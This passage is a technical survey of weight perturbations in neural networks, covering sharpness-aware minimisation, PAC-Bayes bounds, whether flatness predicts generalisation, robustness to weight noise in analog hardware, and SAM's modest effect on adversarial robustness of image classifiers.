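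*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the size of the smallest weight change that changes a prediction. In the two-input model, this size is the margin divided by the length of the input: 0.71 for A and 0.32 for B. The smallest weight change that brings both margins to zero at once is $(-2, 1)$, which has length 2.24 and cancels the weights entirely. If each example gets its own input change, a length of 0.22 is enough.

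### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

For a single example, the two kinds of perturbation can be interchangeable. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Then

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+V)x, \qquad \text{where } V = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

This holds because $Vx = W\delta$, which follows from $x^\top x = \|x\|_2^2$. The layers after this one receive the same values in both cases, so the network's output is the same.

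Many other matrices would work, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that this $V$ is the unique smallest one by the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of all the matrix's entries. This $V$ also has no effect on inputs at right angles to $x$. They study how a language model uses its prompt, treating the prompt's effect on one layer's output as a change to the next layer's input. In a small ten-layer model, replacing the prompt with the equivalent weight changes gave the same outputs to within about one part in a million.

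The size of $V$ is $\|W\delta\|_2 / \|x\|_2$, which is at most $\|W\|_2\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. So $V$ is no larger relative to $W$ than $\delta$ is relative to $x$. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a $\delta$ of about 6% of the image's length, so a weight change of at most about 6% could have the same effect.

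In the two-input model, the attack on A corresponds to the weight change $V = (-0.3, -0.3)$, which gives weights of $(1.7, -1.3)$. A's margin falls to 0.2, exactly as under the input attack, but these weights raise B's margin from 0.5 to 1.1. B's own attack corresponds to a different weight change, $(0.06, 0.18)$, which raises A's margin to 0.62.

A single $V$ can reproduce both attacks only if it satisfies one equation for each example. Here the solution is $(-1.2, 0.6)$, which shrinks both weights to 40% of their size. This $V$ is about three times as long as the change needed for A alone and seven times as long as the change needed for B alone. When there are more examples than input values, as in the CIFAR-10 training set with its 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, the equations generally have no solution.

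In a convolutional layer, changing the weights cannot generally reproduce an arbitrary change to the outputs, even for a single image. The layer slides small filters over the image and reuses the same weights at every position, so a filter can have far fewer weights than outputs. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, for example, has 27 weights but produces 1,024 outputs for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each position.

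Dherin and colleagues found the same limit with prompts, since the exact weight change depends on which word the model is processing. They instead used least squares to fit one fixed change to a set of inputs, then tested it on new ones. With few inputs, the change fitted those inputs well and new ones poorly, but the gap narrowed as they increased the number of inputs from 1 to 100. The model had one layer and was trained on a simple regression task, and the fixed change remained an approximation.

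An attack on the image can also be rewritten as a weight change deeper in the network. The attack changes the features that reach a later layer, and a change to that layer's weights could have the same effect. Walter and colleagues use a version of this at the penultimate layer to derive their robustness guarantee. Their weight change has relative size at most $C\|\delta\|_2/r$, where $C$ limits how much the earlier layers can amplify a change and $r$ is the smallest length of the features. If the earlier layers amplify changes strongly, a tiny change to the image can correspond to a weight change well outside the region where the loss is flat.

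### How the two gradients constrain each other

The two gradients of a first layer have a factor in common. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, $Wx$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top g.$$

The Frobenius norm of $g\,x^\top$ is $\|g\|_2\|x\|_2$, and $W^\top$ can stretch $g$ by at most $\|W\|_2$. Combining these gives

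$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F.$$

This inequality comes from *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021), which states it for the network's output instead of the loss. If the loss on an example is insensitive to the first layer's weights, it is also insensitive to the input, provided that the weights are not too large and the input is not too small. The reverse does not follow, because $W^\top g$ can be close to zero even when $g$ is not.

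*Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses this kind of relation to convert a weight radius $\rho$ into a matching input radius $r$. Setting the loss increases from the two perturbations equal gives $r \approx (L_w/L_x)\,\rho$, where $L_w$ and $L_x$ measure the output's sensitivity to the weights and the input. In the two-input model, a weight change of 0.1 matches an input change of 0.032 for A and 0.071 for B. The paper concludes that a larger $\rho$ in SAM leads to a larger radius of robustness. I think this goes too far, because the conversion assumes that each example has its own worst weight change, while in SAM the examples share one.

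The difference could be large. Take a fully connected first layer with $\|W\|_2 = 2$ and a CIFAR-10 image of length 28. By the inequality, a weight change of 0.05 chosen for that image alone would match an L2 input change of at least 0.7, which is more than the standard L2 budget of 0.5. If SAM protected every image from its own worst weight change of that size, we would expect considerable robustness. However, a low loss under one shared weight change does not guarantee that protection for an individual image.

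The inequality fails if we replace the weight gradient of one example with the average over a batch. In the two-input model, the average weight gradient has length 0.189. The largest value of $\|w\|_2/\|x\|_2$ is 3.16, so a batch version would limit the typical input gradient to about 0.60, but both input gradients have length 0.84.

Ma and Ying avoid this problem by averaging squares, which cannot cancel. They consider a network with a single output $f$, trained with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$ until it fits every training example exactly. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. The Hessian of the loss on one example is

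$$\nabla_w f\,\nabla_w f^\top + (f-y)\,\nabla_w^2 f.$$

At a perfect fit the second term is zero, and the trace of what remains is $\|\nabla_w f\|_2^2$. Averaging over the training set and applying the inequality to each example gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|_2^2}\;\text{Tr}(H).$$

Flat weights limit the network's average sensitivity to its inputs if flatness means low curvature averaged over all directions. Adding small Gaussian noise to the weights measures this kind of flatness, since the average rise in loss is proportional to the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights. But the result covers only the input gradient at the training images, so without further assumptions it does not limit the network's sensitivity 8/255 away from an image or on new images.

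Ma and Ying also measured the two sensitivities in a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The sensitivities were strongly correlated across many training runs, and both were small after training with large learning rates and small batches. The CIFAR-10 result is encouraging because the derivation doesn't strictly apply to convolutional layers. The weight gradient of a convolutional layer is a sum over positions, and its terms can cancel even within one image.

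The inequality doesn't fully explain this correlation. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) noted that the factor $\|W\|_2^2/\min_i\|x_i\|_2^2$ varies so much that the right-hand side can rise while sharpness falls. They derived more stable bounds by including all linear layers and replacing the minimum with an average. Their sensitivity measures correlated with sharpness in 181 pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier.

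They also warn that sharpness is unreliable for the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. If a network has very large weights, its loss can have almost no curvature just because its predictions are confident, as in the two-input model with its weights multiplied by 1,000. They calculated sharpness for the transformers from the squared loss instead.

### Rescaling the layers

Sharpness can change even when the network's outputs do not. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Its input gradients, adversarial examples and robust accuracy also stay the same.

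The weight gradients change, however. The enlarged layer's gradient is divided by 10, because moving one of its weights by 0.1 is now a much smaller relative change, and the shrunken layer's gradient is multiplied by 10. If both gradients had length 1 before, their combined length grows from $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$ to $\sqrt{0.01+100} \approx 10$. A perturbation within the same budget $\rho$ can therefore raise the loss about seven times as much, to first order. The Hessian trace changes even more, because the enlarged layer's contribution is divided by 100 and the shrunken layer's is multiplied by 100. If each layer contributed 1 before, the total grows from 2 to about 100.

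This is the other reason *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets each layer's budget relative to its weights. The enlarged layer gets ten times the budget and has a tenth of the gradient, so the product stays the same. The first-layer inequality is also unaffected, because it multiplies the gradient by $\|W\|_2$. Ma and Ying's bound loses this property when it replaces the first layer's sensitivity with the trace for the whole network.

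*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) offers a more general solution by treating all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and measuring flatness between such points. For networks that fit their training data perfectly under the squared loss, Miyagawa proves that this flatness still limits the average input sensitivity. The bound includes a constant that depends on how one picks a representative from each set of equivalent networks, so it may be loose. The bound avoids the rescaling problem, but like Ma and Ying's, it is an average over the training examples and doesn't guarantee robustness to larger changes in any particular image.

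### A separate weight change for each example

An algorithm could also give each example its own weight change, as PGD training does with inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|v_i\|\le\rho} L(w+v_i, x_i, y_i).$$

Perturbing the weights separately for each example is at least as strong as a shared change, but it takes much more computation. A computer can process a batch of differently perturbed images with one set of weights, but perturbing the weights differently for each example requires a separate copy of the network for each one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, count $2n$ forward and $2n$ backward passes for a batch of $n$ examples, where SAM needs two of each for the entire batch.

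They propose a cheaper approximation called δ-SAM. It still uses one shared change, but gives some examples more influence over its direction. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Add a small random change $r$ to the weights and compute each example's loss at $w+r$, $w-r$ and $w$.
2. Use these losses to estimate how quickly each example's gradient changes, and give more weight to examples where it changes faster.
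3. Compute the gradient of the reweighted batch and rescale it to length $\rho$ to get $v$.
4. Update the network using the ordinary, unweighted loss at $w+v$.

The reweighting comes from calculating how per-example changes would alter the training gradient. Zhou and colleagues assume that each example's Hessian has the form $a_i \nabla L_i \nabla L_i^\top$, with $a_i > 0$. The extra gradient from per-example changes is then proportional to $\sum_i a_i\|\nabla L_i\|_2\,\nabla L_i$. One backward pass can compute this sum if each example's loss is multiplied by $a_i\|\nabla L_i\|_2$, treated as a constant.

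Logistic regression satisfies the assumption exactly, so the two-input model can show the method's effect. With exact example weights instead of estimates, B gets about 2.2 times as much influence as A, and the shared change becomes about $(0.021, 0.098)$. B's margin falls by 0.157, close to its worst case of 0.158, but A's margin rises by 0.059 instead of 0.05. In this case, δ-SAM moves the shared change closer to the worst case for B, the more sensitive example, but also makes it help A more. Reweighting can reproduce some of the effect of per-example changes on training, but it cannot make one change harmful to both examples.

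Zhou and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on two small tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the loss under separate weight changes with $\rho = 0.05$ and the median accuracy over five runs.

| Training | MRPC, loss under attack | MRPC, accuracy | RTE, loss under attack | RTE, accuracy |
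|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.93 | 84.6% | 2.97 | 67.9% |
| SAM | 0.62 | 86.8% | 0.78 | 68.6% |
| δ-SAM | 0.59 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 69.3% |
| Separate weight changes | 0.50 | 88.2% | 0.65 | 70.0% |

A shared change already gives most of the reduction in loss that separate changes give, which is more than the two-input model would suggest. δ-SAM closes about a quarter of the remaining gap in loss and half of the gap in accuracy. On average, it takes 18% more compute than SAM. With batches of 16, training with separate changes took about seven times as much compute as δ-SAM. The ranking is the same on both tasks, but the differences in accuracy are tiny. On RTE's development set of 277 examples, δ-SAM gets two more answers right than SAM, and separate changes get two more right than δ-SAM.

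## Sharpness-aware minimisation: perturbing weights on clean data

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a counterpart of PGD adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights and leaves the images unaltered. It is meant to improve accuracy on new images rather than resistance to an attacker. Networks trained with SAM often generalise better, but researchers disagree about why.

### The algorithm

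Write $L(w)$ for the average loss over a set of clean examples. Foret and colleagues want weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v).$$

SAM approximates the worst $v$ with the first-order step from the previous section, which rescales the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ to length $\rho$:

$$v = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

SAM then needs the gradient of $L(w+v)$ with respect to $w$. Since $v$ itself depends on $w$, the full derivative contains second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive to compute. SAM ignores them and treats $v$ as a constant. Each update works as follows:

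1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch's loss at $w$.
2. Move the weights to $w + v$, with $v = \rho g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ of the same batch's loss at $w + v$.
4. Go back to $w$ and update it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta g'$.

This takes two forward and two backward passes, which is twice the computation of ordinary training and about the same as training on FGSM examples. The step has length exactly $\rho$, so no projection is needed. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that the gain in accuracy doesn't even require dividing by $\|g\|_2$.

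In the two-example logistic model from the previous section, the weights are $(2, -1)$ and the average gradient is $(0, 0.189)$, so a budget of 0.1 gives $v = (0, 0.1)$. At the shifted weights, example B has a smaller margin than example A and contributes more to the gradient, which becomes about $(0.012, 0.219)$. With a learning rate of 1, SAM moves the weights to about $(1.99, -1.22)$, while ordinary gradient descent moves them to $(2, -1.19)$.

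For a small $\rho$, the second gradient is approximately

$$g' \approx g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. The extra term is the gradient of $\rho\|g\|_2$, so SAM behaves roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on steep slopes.

### Gains in ordinary accuracy

SAM became popular because it improved networks that already worked well. In 2020, Foret and colleagues used it to reduce the test error of a WideResNet-28-10 from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

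Gains in newer experiments are similar in size. Jacobson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and got 79.31% accuracy with ordinary training and 81.15% with SAM at $\rho = 0.2$. Larger budgets lowered accuracy to 78.34% at $\rho = 0.5$, which is below ordinary training, and to 72.34% at $\rho = 0.8$.

The number of examples that share a weight perturbation, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion call $m$, also matters. They trained with batches of 128 images and compared SAM's usual practice of one perturbation per batch ($m = 128$) with a single perturbation computed from the whole training set, and with random noise. Only the per-batch version improved accuracy substantially.

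They tested two explanations for the benefit of a small $m$. The first was that a single step comes closer to the worst case when fewer examples share it, but taking more steps did not help. The second was that small groups change the behaviour of batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its values using averages over the batch, but a small $m$ still improved accuracy in networks without such layers. According to the survey of variants in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experiments on Friendly SAM, a later variant, suggest that most of SAM's benefit comes from the part of the gradient that differs from batch to batch rather than from the gradient of the full training loss.

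### How well one step finds the worst case

PGD training usually takes seven or ten steps per batch, because a network can learn to resist a single-step attack. SAM takes only one step, which can raise the loss far less than the worst-case perturbation would. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with 100 steps of projected gradient ascent on the weights, at $\rho = 0.1$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and groups of 1,024 images, the 100 steps raised the loss by up to ten times as much as SAM's single step.

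However, training with the better search, which takes ten steps instead of one, left the test error on CIFAR-10 about the same and lowered the best $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.05. A stronger attack on the weights seems mostly to make the perturbation more severe at the same $\rho$, whereas a stronger attack on the images usually makes PGD training more robust, at least up to a point.

Chen and Zhou (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, so finding a point with a higher loss doesn't automatically give a better update. They argue that the quality of the update depends on whether $g'$ points from $w$ towards the worst point nearby.

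They plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training and found that $g'$ points closer to the worst point than $g$ does, though often inaccurately. They also proved a version of this for a loss that is quadratic near $w$ and curves upwards in every direction. Far enough from $w$, such a loss is higher along $g'$ than along $g$, and higher still along some combination of the two. This is because the approximation for $g'$ multiplies by $H$, which strengthens the directions with the most curvature, and these dominate the loss farther from $w$.

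Taking more ascent steps can worsen SAM's update direction, because the ascent path may curve and the gradient at its end may then be unhelpful when applied at $w$. Chen and Zhou illustrated this with a simulated two-dimensional loss, so the evidence for real networks is less direct.

By Danskin's theorem, if $v$ were the exact and only maximum, the gradient at $w+v$ would be the gradient of the worst-case loss. If that maximum were on the edge of the budget, the gradient would also point in the same direction as $v$. The two directions can differ when the search stops early, whether after one step or ten.

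Chen and Zhou propose a variant, XSAM, that searches for the direction explicitly. It occasionally measures the loss in several directions within the plane spanned by $v$ and the last gradient, and it then moves the weights away from the one with the highest loss. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2.39 hours with XSAM and 2.35 with SAM, and they report consistently better accuracy for XSAM.

Wang and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that SAM mostly responds to slope instead of curvature. Expanding the loss at the shifted weights gives

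$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v.$$

Flatness at a minimum concerns the last term, which measures curvature, but the middle term dominates for most of training and becomes small only near the end. LE-SAM fixes the rise in loss instead of the distance. It sets $\rho = \sigma/\|g\|_2$, up to a cap. Below the cap, the middle term equals the constant $\sigma$ and only the curvature term varies. In the reported experiments, LE-SAM gives better accuracy than SAM and its other variants.

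It is less clear that LE-SAM works for the stated reason. If it treats $v$ as a constant, as SAM does, its update for a small $\sigma$ is approximately $g + \sigma Hg/\|g\|_2^2$. This is the gradient of $L + \sigma\log\|g\|_2$, so LE-SAM still penalises the slope, but logarithmically. The gain could come from this different penalty or from a radius that grows as the gradients shrink.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

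The formal case for SAM comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gives a convenient version. Let $u$ be random noise, $n$ the number of training examples and $L$ the share of examples that the network misclassifies. With probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of training data,

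$$\mathbb{E}_u[L_{\text{test}}(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_u[L_{\text{train}}(w+u)] + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2n}{q}\right)}.$$

The first term on the right is small if the network still classifies its training images correctly when noise shifts its weights. The KL term is the divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a "prior", a distribution over weights chosen without looking at the data. It measures how specific the trained weights are.

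Suppose that the noise in each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation. For weight $i$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a value $z$ is

$$\frac{z^2 - (z-w_i)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2zw_i - w_i^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The average of $z$ is $w_i$, so the average of this expression is $w_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Adding up all the weights gives $\mathrm{KL} = \|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, with $\sigma = a\|w\|_2$, the norm cancels:

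$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2a^2\|w\|_2^2} = \frac{1}{2a^2}.$$

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applies the same argument to the adversarial loss but prints this term as $1/(2a)$, apparently by mistake. Either way, the term is constant for a given $a$, so the bound then depends only on how well the network tolerates noise of that relative size.

The prior cannot depend on the training data, but $\sigma = a\|w\|_2$ does, because training determines $w$. The usual remedy is to fix a list of possible priors in advance and use the closest one, which adds only small terms to the bound. The bound also describes the network with noise added to its weights, not the one people use, so Foret and colleagues assume that adding noise to the trained weights doesn't lower the test loss.

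More noise reduces the bound's KL term but raises the training error. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a bound with the same trade-off for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Its sharpness term grows as $\sigma^2$, while its norm term falls roughly as $1/\sigma$.

The simple version of the bound gives almost no information about large networks. Noise with standard deviation $a\|w\|_2$ in each of $k$ weights has a total length of about $a\sqrt{k}\,\|w\|_2$. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million weights, so noise as long as the weight vector means $a \approx 1/6{,}000$ and a KL term of about 18 million. With 50,000 training images, the square-root term is then about 76, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Less noise makes the square-root term larger. Dziugaite and Roy obtained meaningful bounds in 2017 by optimising the noise numerically,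 but the justification for SAM doesn't use their method.

### Why the bound does not explain SAM

The bound uses the average loss under random noise, whereas SAM minimises the maximum loss within a radius. Foret and colleagues connect the two by observing that an average can't exceed a maximum. Gaussian noise in $k$ weights almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, so the average loss under noise is at most about the highest loss within a slightly larger radius. Replacing the average with this maximum keeps the bound true but weakens it by making the right-hand side larger.

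Computing a separate maximum for each batch weakens the guarantee further, because the average of the batches' separate worst-case losses is at least as high as the worst-case loss for all of them together. The guarantee is therefore tightest for random noise, looser for one weight change shared by the whole training set, and loosest for one change per batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly the reverse in practice, since only the per-batch change improved accuracy substantially.

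This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a method with a loose guarantee can still work well. But it means the theorem gives no reason to prefer worst-case changes to random ones. A better explanation would have to account for that preference and the advantage of small groups.

### Does flatness predict generalisation?

SAM might still work by finding flatter minima, even if the bound can't show it. That explanation would be more convincing if flatter minima generally had lower test error.

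Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection in 2017. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes its sharpness but not its outputs, so a network can be made arbitrarily sharp without affecting its test error. Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year, partly by experiment. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. Nothing learned from random labels can generalise, yet among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correct images perfectly, and test error rose with the number of random labels, but sharpness predicted test error poorly. The norm of the weights predicted it better, as did norm and sharpness combined.

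Kwon and colleagues replied to the rescaling objection in 2021 with adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to the weight itself. With an L∞ budget, weight $i$ may change by at most $\rho|w_i|$. As with layer budgets set relative to the weights, rescaling then has no effect on sharpness. Their training method, ASAM, uses the L2 version, in which the vector of relative changes $v_i/w_i$ may have length at most $\rho$. The best first-order step is then

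$$v_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}},$$

so large weights move more than small ones. Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness correlated better with test error than ordinary sharpness did, but their evidence came from small datasets.

The link between sharpness and generalisation did not carry over to larger networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured the adaptive sharpness of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation and data augmentation. They allowed each weight to change by up to 0.2% and searched for the worst change with Auto-PGD, an image attack from AutoAttack that they adapted to weights. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so sharper networks tended to do as well as or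 better than flatter ones.

Adaptive sharpness still falls when a network merely becomes more confident, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured it with the logits rescaled to a standard size, but the correlation was still poor. Across their experiments, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than test error. In several cases, sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) found the same for versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. For these models, measuring sharpness layer by layer worked better than using a single figure for the whole network.

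These studies compare networks that differ in many ways, and a learning rate that affects both sharpness and accuracy could hide a real effect of flatness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a more direct comparison. For a given batch size, networks trained with SAM were flatter and more accurate than ordinary ones. But a SAM network trained with batches of 1,024 had a higher test error than an ordinary network trained with batches of 128, even though the SAM network was flatter. The errors were 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100.

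So flatness may accompany SAM's gains without causing them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM instead changes which of the many perfect fits to the training data gradient descent reaches. They proved this for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each coefficient is a product of weights. For a certain class of problems, SAM finds a solution that generalises better than ordinary gradient descent's, and the advantage is larger when each example gets its own weight change. The proof explains the benefit of small groups, which the PAC-Bayes bound doesn't. Whether the same mechanism operates in deep networks remains open.

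### Weight noise in low-power hardware

Flatness is useful on hardware that alters the weights, whether or not it also improves ordinary accuracy. Tsai and colleagues mention chips that save energy by running at a low voltage, which can flip stored bits at random. Jacobson and colleagues studied analog chips and asked whether SAM prepares a network for them better than the obvious method, training with random weight noise.

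The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the best training setting for each level of test noise. The "ramped" columns come from runs that raised the perturbation gradually from zero.

| Test noise | Ordinary | SAM | Random noise | SAM, ramped | Random noise, ramped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 79.12% | 77.65% | 79.49% | 78.26% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.82% | 76.26% | 77.61% | 77.00% |
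| 0.05 | 56.21% | 66.51% | 71.04% | 68.11% | 72.43% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 53.61% | 61.36% | 60.24% | 65.27% |

SAM does better than training with random noise when the test noise is small and much worse when it is large. At a noise level of 0.03, the difference is too small to tell which is better, because results varied by about a point between runs.

SAM's lead at 0.02 comes mostly from its higher accuracy without noise. The best SAM network there loses 1.15 points to the noise, from 80.27% to 79.12%, about the same as the 1.04 points lost by the best network trained on random noise.

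A network should need a larger training perturbation to withstand more noise, and this was true when the training perturbations were random. SAM's best budget, however, hardly changed as the noise increased, and its largest budget gave no benefit over ordinary training at any noise level. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. The loss rose much more steeply along SAM's small steps than along the larger random ones, and SAM's steps quickly pushed the weights into flat regions. The loss changes little there, so the gradients are tiny and training stalls before it finds a low loss. The gradients were smallest in the early epochs, when the learning rate is highest and the updates matter most.

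Ramping the perturbation both tested this explanation and served as a remedy. It raised SAM's best final budget from 0.3 to 1.0. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised SAM's accuracy on the training images under noise of 0.05 from 12.82% to 51.64%. Stalled training was therefore a large part of the problem, but it may not be all of it, since ramped SAM still trails ramped random noise by five points at the highest noise level in the table.

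With both ordinary training and SAM, accuracy under weight noise peaked and then declined late in training, while clean accuracy kept improving. Robust accuracy declines in a similar way in robust overfitting. Training with strong random noise prevented the decline under weight noise, but no SAM budget did.

Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two real memory technologies, whose errors depend on the stored value in more complicated ways. On SONOS flash memory, which has small errors, SAM with a constant budget reached 80.28%, against 78.95% for training with random noise. Ordinary training scored 79.31%, the same as without errors, so SAM's advantage on this device is again its better clean accuracy. On resistive memory, where the errors were about ten times as large, training with random noise reached 73.96%, SAM 68.42% and ordinary training 65.61%. Ramping slightly raised the best result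 on each device but lowered SAM's accuracy on resistive memory to 66.16%.

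## Whether perturbing weights alone protects against attacked inputs

SAM trains a network only on clean images, so any resistance to attacked images would be a by-product. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with adversarial training and found that networks trained with SAM withstood weak attacks better than ordinary networks did, without losing accuracy on clean images. Walter and colleagues studied flatness rather than SAM itself, and concluded that flat weights protect a network against small changes to an image but not against the larger changes that most attacks make.

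### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $n$ weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

When $p = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the reliable feature alone gives the right label 90% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 100 matches it 84% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by $\epsilon = 0.05$ can halve the mean of every weak feature, and the sum then has the right sign only 69% of the time. The same attacker can't flip the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1.

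The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The best classifier gives every weak feature the same weight, so Zhang and colleagues set those weights to 1 and let training choose only $w_1$, the weight of the reliable feature. They measure how much the classifier relies on that feature by $W_R = w_1/n$. Ordinary training and adversarial training give

$$W_R^{\text{ord}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_R^{\text{adv}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

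Ordinary training weights each feature by the evidence it carries. The reliable feature $x_1$ changes the log-odds of the label (the log of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities) by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 2.2. A weak feature changes them by $2\eta$ times its value. An attacker lowers the mean of the weak features to $\eta - \epsilon$, so they carry less evidence and adversarial training relies more on $x_1$.

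In the example, adversarial training doubles $w_1$ from 10.99 to 21.97, which doubles $W_R$ from 0.110 to 0.220. Accuracy under attack rises from 87.8% to 90.1%, while clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that robust accuracy increases with $W_R$ up to the value that adversarial training produces.

### How much SAM helps in the model

In this model, SAM moves only $w_1$, by up to $\rho$ in either direction, and looks for the value whose worst neighbour has the highest accuracy. Clean accuracy peaks at $w_1 = 10.99$. Above the peak it declines slowly towards 90%, the accuracy of the reliable feature alone, and below the peak it falls faster. An error on the low side therefore does more damage, so SAM chooses a slightly larger $w_1$ than ordinary training does. Zhang and colleagues prove that SAM always raises $W_R$, and for a small $\rho$ they estimate

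$$W_R^{\text{SAM}} \approx W_R^{\text{ord}}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM raises $W_R$ by 0.17%, whereas adversarial training with the same budget doubles it. By the formula, SAM would need a $\rho$ of about 1.22 to double $W_R$, which is too large for an approximation that assumes $\rho$ is small.

Even the 0.17% is too high, because the proof drops a factor of $1/(2n)$ from an exponent between two steps. With the factor restored, the relative gain is $\rho^2/(3n)$ instead of $\frac{2}{3}\rho^2$, which is 200 times smaller in the example, or about 0.0008%. SAM would then need a $\rho$ of about 17 to match adversarial training. Solving the model numerically, without the approximation, gives about 18. Both are larger than 10.99, the weight that ordinary training produces.

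The correction also changes the paper's relation between the two budgets to $\eta/\epsilon \approx 1 + 3n/\rho^2$. In the example, a weight budget of 0.1 is then equivalent to an input budget of about 0.000003, whereas the published relation gives 0.0007.

The model therefore supports the direction of the effect but predicts a negligible size. This result also depends on fixing the other weights. If training could set all of them, it could multiply every weight by a large constant, which would leave the classifier's predictions unchanged and make any fixed $\rho$ irrelevant.

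Zhang and colleagues also argue, more informally, that a layer that tolerates changes to its weights should tolerate changes to its input, since both alter its output. But reproducing the effect of an input attack generally requires a different weight change for each example, and SAM uses the same change for the whole batch. Neither argument explains why SAM would make image classifiers noticeably more robust.

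### Results against weak attacks

The effect is much larger in the experiments than in the model. Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 32/255. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary, stochastic gradient descent | 94.5% | 31.7% |
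| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% |
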